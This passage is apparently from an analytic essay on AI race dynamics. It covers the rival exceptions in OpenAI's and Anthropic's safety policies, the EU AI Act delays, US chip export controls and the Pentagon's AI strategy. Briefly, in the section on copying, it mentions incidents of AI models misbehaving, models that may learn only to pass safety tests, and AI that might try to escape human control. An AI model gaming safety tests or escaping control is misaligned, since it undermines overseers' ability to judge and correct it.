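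That is a reasonable defence of shorter tests for small updates, but a weaker one for new models. Automated tests find only the kinds of danger they were designed to find. OpenAI also chose how often to release. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies skip testing when an early release would win them enough customers. OpenAI had that incentive as well as better tools.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

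OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with this potential, such as one that gives a novice meaningful help with making a known biological weapon. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this statement.

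The exception is narrower than it sounds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It can then lower its own safeguards only if it meets these conditions:

- It judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

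OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If a terrorist can get instructions from one chatbot, a refusal from another makes less difference.

A second unprotected model may still make some difference. Suppose each unprotected model gives a terrorist an independent 10 per cent chance of getting instructions that work. With two such models the chance is 19 per cent, so the second adds almost as much danger as the first. OpenAI would have to judge whether such an increase was "meaningful" while it had a commercial reason to decide that it wasn't. The third condition is weaker than it seems, because it compares OpenAI only with the careless developer. If every company had the same rule, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

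Anthropic's equivalent set of rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had contained an exception for rivals since 2023. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an article for the research organisation GovAI.

| Version | How rivals affected Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It could loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. |
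| October 2024 | It could lower them if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. |
| February 2026 | It starts from a lower level, and promises to go higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. |

The 2026 version also dropped an apparent promise to stop developing and releasing models if Anthropic could not keep the risk acceptable. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

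The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. So Anthropic was changing its rules in response to a danger it expected, much as a company that fears falling behind may act before any rival has overtaken it.

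Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides its rivals in an announcement published the same day. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that the American government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that it might be impossible for any company to build the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund write that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could force the company to pause or adopt very costly safeguards.

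Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards and made them depend on what its competitors do, but it did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". |
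| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good. |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match for the same cost or less. | To "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but not necessarily to delay. |

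A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large team of leading researchers in a field that affects international security.

None of these promises would make Anthropic delay if it were level with or behind careless competitors, which is when it would be most tempted to hurry. The first promise follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a lead allows a team to be careful. But Anthropic has to delay only while it believes its lead is significant, and estimates of a lead can differ by months. If it mistakenly feared that others were close, it would no longer be bound by the promise.

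The second promise matches how a careful player behaves in a Stag Hunt, and it becomes more fragile as the number of players grows. If each competitor independently has a 90 per cent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all of them are is 73 per cent with three competitors and 43 per cent with eight. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

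A member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new policy with tying the company to the mast, according to Semafor. But rivals have little reason to relax if a company can drop its promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a model in which a leader can sometimes do better by binding itself to be safe, even though it then loses the race.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also argue that if competition keeps any one company from being careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for this problem. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*,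 he argues that they stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had tried to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the industry is still to blame when competition leads a company to break a promise.

### The race to the top

A race to the top is competition in which safer practices win staff, customers or reputation, so rivals copy them. Amodei says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how it is supposed to work. Anthropic develops and publishes ways of making models safer, and other companies use them. It also adopts responsible practices, which attract employees who care about them. When someone accepts a job because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost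 always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed risk analyses, which should help the public oversee the industry.

Game theory gives some support to this idea. If a reputation for caution brought in enough staff and sales, it would change companies' incentives as the fine did in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, without anyone having to enforce it. AI researchers are scarce enough for their preferences to matter. But a reputation for caution would attract them only if they could tell which company was more careful and cared about that more than about pay or working on the best model.

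A company gives up less by publishing a technique than by holding back a product. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from most customers, giving up those sales so that selected organisations could repair their software first. Their head start was limited because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks five months later.

Anthropic kept competing despite the restriction, and by June it was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. A company with a clear lead can keep a model private without losing many customers. Google kept its chatbot private before November 2022, and OpenAI took the market. Anthropic and Google held back for different reasons, but other executives deciding whether to wait can consider both examples.

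### What rivals have copied

The best evidence that companies copy each other comes from their safety policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. By the time Williams and Freund wrote in 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had such policies, many modelled on Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies in their rules for AI developers.

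Similar timing does not prove copying, since companies all faced the same new technology and the same worried public. But OpenAI has acknowledged borrowing some ideas from competitors. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, it wrote that its adoption of two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and the other on whether its safeguards are adequate, "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In the next footnote, it credited Meta with helping to shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

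Anthropic says that some companies have also built filters like its own against biological weapons. This is better evidence of its influence than written policies, which are easy to copy, because filters cost money to develop and run. It judges that other parts of its plan have worked less well. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was usually too ambiguous.

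Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI announced its own six months later, in the document where it acknowledged borrowing from Anthropic's policy. OpenAI may have thought of the exception independently, but a company that reads a rival's safety policy for ideas will find the loopholes as well as the precautions. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adopting the risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

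A more recent practice is to let in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the end of that month. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for doing so.

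Karpf doubts that voluntary inspection will work. He argues that banks accept inspectors because governments make them, and that inspectors who depend on a company's goodwill tend to side with it. Pay makes this worse, because an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at neighbouring desks earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. If so, the hiring race undermines one of the practices the race to the top is supposed to spread.

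Copying is also hard to check. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on safety tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. A rival could therefore match Anthropic's scores without making its models any safer.

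Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their trial-and-error training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. Slowing training is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a policy, and two close competitors did it at around the same time. This fits the Stag Hunt, but the incidents may explain the slowdowns without any copying, since a company whose models have just misbehaved has good reason to slow down whatever its rivals do.

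Customers sometimes reward caution. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days its app topped Apple's download chart. But the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios. Downloads are a weak measure of loyalty, since people may have been curious about a company in the news.

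### The cost of staying in front

Amodei admits that his strategy has a difficulty. A leading company has more influence over the others, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

OpenAI's code red over Claude is good evidence for his admission. When Anthropic releases a better model, the company may attract researchers and spread its safety practices, but it also frightens competitors into working faster. By December 2025 Anthropic had 40 per cent of the business market for AI models and OpenAI had 27 per cent, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. OpenAI disputes these figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry.

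Whether the strategy reduces the danger overall depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that rivals' copying of Anthropic's precautions cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that each month sooner that powerful AI arrives because of Anthropic raises that chance by 2 per cent of its value. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than about five months. If the copying cuts the chance by a twentieth instead, the limit is about two and a half months.

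Some of the acceleration would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI has also declared code reds over Google and DeepSeek, and Anthropic's researchers would presumably have worked on AI elsewhere. Some of the benefits might also have come without Anthropic, since other companies might eventually have written their own safety policies.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing Amodei wants governments to require of everyone. A slowdown could also preserve Anthropic's lead, although a sincere company pursuing a race to the top would make the same proposals. Karpf thinks Amodei's commercial plans are more revealing, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

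## What governments do when they think they are behind

Unlike a company, a government that fears falling behind can forbid exports, change the law and spend public money, so it can slow a foreign rival as well as help its own side. Governments have mostly responded by building up their own capacity, loosening rules at home, holding the rival back, or relying on a stronger partner. One response can undermine another. If a country sells chips to its partners, for instance, its rival may end up using some of those chips.

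### Building at home

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a 24-page document with more than 90 actions for the federal government, according to Good Morning America (2025). *White House unveils comprehensive AI strategy*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, lists the plan's three parts: faster innovation, American infrastructure for AI, and diplomacy and security.

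The preamble mixes fear with ambition. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, Trump warns that competitors are racing to exploit AI and concludes that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That is more than the parity a government could accept if it only feared being dominated.

A government can pay for AI capacity itself or make it easier for companies to build. The American plan relies mostly on companies. It tells federal agencies to find and repeal regulations that might hold AI back, including environmental ones. It is hard to know how much construction this has added, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already had the money and their own reasons to build data centres.

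China's government is more directly involved. Chatham House reports that Chinese investment in AI was set to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion, compared with $110 billion of private investment in the United States. The American figure leaves out public money, so the real gap is probably larger. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a programme called "AI Plus", which sets targets for how widely people use AI rather than how capable the models are. It aims for take-up of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. This fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers care most about diffusion.

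Beijing also wants to stop depending on foreign technology, and it expects private companies to help. Chatham House notes that this aim has gained momentum as competition with the United States and its allies has increased. Chips are the hardest foreign technology to replace, because China cannot buy the best machines for making them.

The European Commission plans to build several very large AI computing centres, which it calls gigafactories. These would probably run on American-designed chips made in Taiwan. A foreign government couldn't easily switch off computers on European soil, but Europe would still need foreign suppliers to replace or add to them.

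### Loosening the rules in the United States

Complying with rules takes companies time and money. A government that thinks its rival's companies avoid this burden has a reason to loosen its own rules. The rival may then do the same, which would be a race to the bottom. But loosening a rule helps a country catch up only if the rule was slowing it down.

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the Trump administration has mainly gone after the laws of individual states. Its argument is that companies can't compete with China if they have to follow many different sets of rules. It has tried several ways of overriding them:

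- **Federal money.** Under the Action Plan, the White House budget office works with agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award some kinds of funding, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes.
- **Legislation.** In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again looking for support for a measure to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
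- **Lawsuits.** In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.
- **A new reading of existing law.** In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's.

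Federal attempts to override state AI laws have had modest results so far. The main attempts over the past year were not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. By November, one of the draft's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, wanted to leave stronger state laws in place.

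Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but the legislature had already amended the law once, so it may have had its own doubts.

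It is also unclear how this helps the United States compete with China. Colorado's 2024 law was mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Repealing it may make it cheaper for an employer or a bank to use AI, but it would hardly help OpenAI build a better model than DeepSeek's.

### Europe's delayed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Before it passed, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for the models underneath these systems, citing competitiveness, according to Chatham House.

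In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The law firm White & Case lists the new dates in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

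| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI used on its own, for example in hiring or policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, for example medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
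| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material, or sexual images of real people without consent | No such rule | 2 December 2026 |

The new law tightens some regulation and loosens some. Besides the new ban, it gives more powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. But it also takes machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and companies now only have to take steps to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough.

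The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the changes to the EU's AI Act came with talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". It sounded as if the EU had listened to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report on EU competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, and is disappointed that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly buy time.

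Competitiveness was one reason for the delay, but the official technical standards also weren't ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it is complying with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, records that the two bodies responsible for the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what the rules meant, so the EU had a good reason to wait regardless of its rivals.

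Chatham House gives more weight to outside pressure. It attributes Europe's broader shift from safety towards competitiveness to industry lobbying, fear of an American backlash, and worry about stifling growth. Both explanations may be true, since missing standards explain why the EU needed a delay but not why it also narrowed some of the rules.

The delay harms the people the rules were meant to protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the delay amounted to a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy. He gave the example of a person who doesn't get a loan because of a biased AI model and never finds out why.

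As in Colorado, the delayed rules mostly cover the use of AI. Europe is furthest behind in making frontier models, and the rules for those were not delayed. A European developer trying to catch up with Anthropic therefore gains little, though European banks and hospitals may adopt AI sooner. Even that is uncertain, because White & Case advises companies that the extra time doesn't materially reduce their work.

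### Controls that come and go

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold China back by restricting its access to chips. The controls have become stricter over time, but the Trump administration loosened them twice before tightening them again.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on selling advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Sellers also need licences to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Tighter |
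| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for the whole world | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | China can apply to buy Nvidia's H200 chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need licences for data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The reversals come from two conflicting aims. The U.S. government wants to keep chips away from China, but it also wants American companies to sell as many as possible to everyone else. The Biden administration tried to do both with the Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three tiers with different limits on the chips they could buy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

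Nvidia and some friendly governments objected to the rule. The Trump administration dropped it days before companies had to comply. Officials said at the time that it would have "stifled American innovation" and relegated dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The H200 was better than any chip China could previously buy legally, though it was not Nvidia's best. Until then the government's default was to refuse such sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, then issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials would judge each application on its merits.

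The US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), and the chips must be tested in an American laboratory. A seller also has to show that the computing power it exports to China in these chips won't exceed half of what American customers have received, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. By comparison, China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022.

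Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". One argument for this view is that Nvidia's sales to Chinese developers take customers from Chinese chipmakers. An opponent could reply that the chips will help China's AI developers immediately, while any harm to its chipmakers would take years to appear.

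### How the remote-access rule works

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. A data centre in Malaysia, say, would buy the chips, and the Chinese company would send its work there over the internet, so no chip had to enter China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes the Republican congressman Michael Lawler warning that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

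The Commerce Department moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The United States has little power over a contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, but American export law still applies to American chips after their first sale. The rule therefore restricts what owners may do with the chips.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. These include companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

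"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

About 760 H100s, a small data centre by current standards, are therefore enough to reach the threshold. The final training of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so 760 H800s would need about five months to repeat it. Larger models would take much longer.

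The rule also deals with some obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies, it may need a licence at that point. The rule still applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server.

Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep using rented American chips to decide which products to show.

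The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that the chips will reach China. No licence is needed if the buyer is an American company. The Commerce Department can penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

The rule may be hard to enforce. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows how a customer will use the chips, and a Chinese company might rent smaller numbers of chips from many unconnected data centres. Spreading the work this way would suit answering users' questions, which separate computers can do independently, better than training a large model, which needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

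### What Chinese companies expect

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that two of China's leading developers were in difficulty. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

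Doubling the time between releases would leave a company much further behind. Suppose each of its models is two months behind the leader at release, which is about how far behind Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the company releases a model every six months, it is eight months behind just before each release and five months behind on average. If it releases one every year, those figures rise to 14 months and eight months.

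This evidence has some weaknesses. The information came from unnamed people, not from the companies, and Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes it loses its access entirely. The new rule also can't explain why GLM-5.5 was late in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on safeguards that make American models harder to distil, which were introduced by OpenAI and Anthropic, not the US government. But the same source expected the chip rule to delay the model further, into 2027.

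On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. This is Z.ai's own claim, but Chinese developers have made similar efficiency gains before.

### Do controls slow China or spur it?

Export controls could weaken China by depriving it of chips, or strengthen it by forcing it to make its own. They may do both at different times, as Chan suggests, so whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how long the competition lasts.

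Suppose that without controls China would buy 100 units of foreign chips a year and make 10 of its own, with domestic production growing by 20 per cent a year. Controls cut foreign purchases to 30 units, but Chinese companies then have to buy Chinese chips, so domestic production grows by 50 per cent a year.

| Year | Chips China gets without controls | Chips China gets with controls |
|---|---|---|
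| 0 | 110 | 40 |
| 3 | 117 | 64 |
| 6 | 130 | 144 |
| 9 | 152 | 414 |

In this example the controls work well for five years and then backfire. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within five years should support them, and someone who expects a competition lasting decades should worry about them. But the result depends on the assumptions. If China's foreign purchases would also have grown by 20 per cent a year without controls, the controls would work for ten years instead of five.

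Nobody knows the real growth rates, but there is some evidence that the controls hurt. China has received far fewer AI chips than the United States, and its companies have resorted to smuggling them in and renting them abroad. In late 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as facing a crisis because the US government and American AI companies were cracking down at the same time.

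That timing may explain why the earlier controls seemed to have so little effect on the gap between the two countries' models. A developer short of chips can save computation through distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones. If distillation and rented chips both made up for the missing hardware, blocking only one would have had a limited effect. Blocking both is a better test of the controls, but that had barely begun by December 2026.

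There is also evidence that controls encourage self-reliance. Meituan trained its June 2026 model entirely on Chinese chips, and Chinese developers have become very good at training models with little computation. But China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so it would have made some of this progress anyway. Training models efficiently is also different from making better chips. It helps a company use whatever hardware it has, and American companies can copy the methods once they are public.

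The reversals probably weaken the controls in two ways. By selling H200s, the United States gives Chinese developers some of the computing power it was trying to deny them. But Beijing has seen the policy change several times and can't count on the sales continuing, so it still has strong reason to develop its own chips.

China's rental of chips abroad shows how slowly the controls can adapt. In May 2026, the Commerce Department had to issue guidance reminding companies that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that this requirement dated from 2023, yet it was still unclear whether Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia had been able to buy the chips.

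### The view from China

American officials usually say the controls are meant to protect national security. Many Chinese commentators see them as part of an effort to keep China down, and they see American proposals to slow AI development the same way.

In September 2026, after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, the state-run newspaper Global Times interviewed several of these commentators for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving quickly. He said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

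The commentators saw little difference between Amodei and politicians who oppose any slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had just said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The commentators thought both men wanted to preserve American dominance and disagreed only about how.

A state newspaper chooses whom to quote, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what Chinese experts believe in private. But the suspicion has some basis. In the letter proposing a slowdown, Amodei also asked for stronger controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. He may sincerely think a slowdown is safe only if China can't use it to overtake, but a Chinese official can't tell this from a plan to stay ahead.

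This is close to the security dilemma that Herz and Jervis describe. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, made much the same point about Americans, telling the Global Times that they assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". If officials in Beijing think Washington will try to contain China whatever China does, they have little to gain from accepting limits on AI and a strong reason to keep building their own chips.

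### Relying on a stronger partner

Most countries can't build a frontier model or make an advanced chip, so they can keep up only by getting access to someone else's. This is quicker and cheaper than building everything at home. In return, the stronger partner gains customers and some influence over the weaker one.

According to Chatham House, the British government promised to regulate AI but has instead focused on attracting American investment and making its business environment more like America's. Many poorer countries likewise put access to computers and data ahead of writing their own rules. Wanting a partner can therefore lead a country to loosen its rules, or never write them, even if it has no hope of leading in AI.

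The United States encourages such arrangements. The Action Plan aimed, among other things, to export American AI, and the US now leads a group of countries called "Pax Silica". Chatham House describes the group as based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage, whereas earlier alliances appealed to shared democratic values. Such a partnership may last as long as it is profitable, but a member that stops being useful has less reason to expect help.

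Malaysia shows what can go wrong. It profited from data centres that bought American chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that one company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the state of Johor. Tang reports that American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, of diverting chips to China.

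In November 2026 the United States changed its chip export rules. A Malaysian company now needs an American licence to import advanced chips, while an American company building nearby does not. Data centres in the region began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. One index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This could mean that data centres expected to lose Chinese business, though rental prices change for many other reasons.

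## Military competition and the pressure to deploy early

Armed forces have more to fear from falling behind than companies do, because a country that loses a war may lose territory or its government. Under the unequal-loss rule, a loss that large can justify preparing for a threat that probably won't come. A military also has trouble judging how likely the threat is, because its rivals hide what they can do.

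### Secrecy, software and speed

There is good evidence that AI progress can take a government by surprise. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a report that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 was a civilian model, and its developer had published a report weeks earlier describing the model it was built on. A government that didn't see R1 coming can't be confident of detecting a secret military system, although its intelligence agencies presumably look harder for weapons than for civilian models.

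Software also makes an army's strength harder to judge from outside. Satellites could photograph the launch sites that the Soviet Union needed for its missiles, but an army can change how a drone recognises targets overnight without changing how the drone looks. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, plans on "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". The strategy is evidence of the American military's intentions, but not of its ability to carry them out. Satellites remain useful for counting drones and ammunition, since a software update can't produce more of them.

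The least supported claim is that the first army to stop waiting for human approval will gain an advantage from faster decisions. Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to approve a target and software takes one second. If a missile is 20 seconds away from a ship, only the software can respond in time. But if a drone needs an hour to find its target, removing the person shortens the whole process by less than 1 per cent. Human review may also prevent enough mistakes to justify the delay. If the software picks 50 wrong targets out of 1,000 and a person catches 40 of them, the review prevents 40 mistaken attacks and adds about eight hours of delay in total.

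Commanders may remove the checks anyway if they believe their rivals have, just as a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage shaped European leaders' preparations before 1914.

### The Pentagon's strategy

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued the American strategy for military AI on 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the department had to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it, so Hegseth was telling his staff to accept the risk of fielding systems that misbehave in order to avoid moving too slowly.

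The memo sets up seven projects, including one to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Each had six months to give a first demonstration. Hegseth also gave more general orders:

- The military should be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this should be a main criterion in choosing suppliers.
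- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The possible barriers include testing and certification.
- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed.

Hegseth ordered measurements of how quickly AI systems reach the troops, how much the troops use them and how much they help with missions, but not of how often they fail. Officials whose superiors check every month how fast they deploy AI have a reason to test it less, whatever their views on alignment.

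There is a reasonable case for deploying new models quickly. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Fable in June, September and November 2026, so a three-month military test would have finished at about the time the next version came out. But a three-month-old model is still good enough for most jobs, and the memo sets the same 30-day deadline for models used to draft letters as for models used to help choose targets.

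Hegseth may not have thought the United States was behind. He wanted the military to "build on its lead" and never mentioned China by name. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* that Emil Michael, Hegseth's under secretary for research, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. The department may therefore see itself as ahead of other armies but behind what the technology allows. Hegseth compared two risks without estimating either. He also did not discuss how rivals might react, though Chinese officers who read the memo have a new reason to shorten their own tests.

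### Anthropic and the Pentagon

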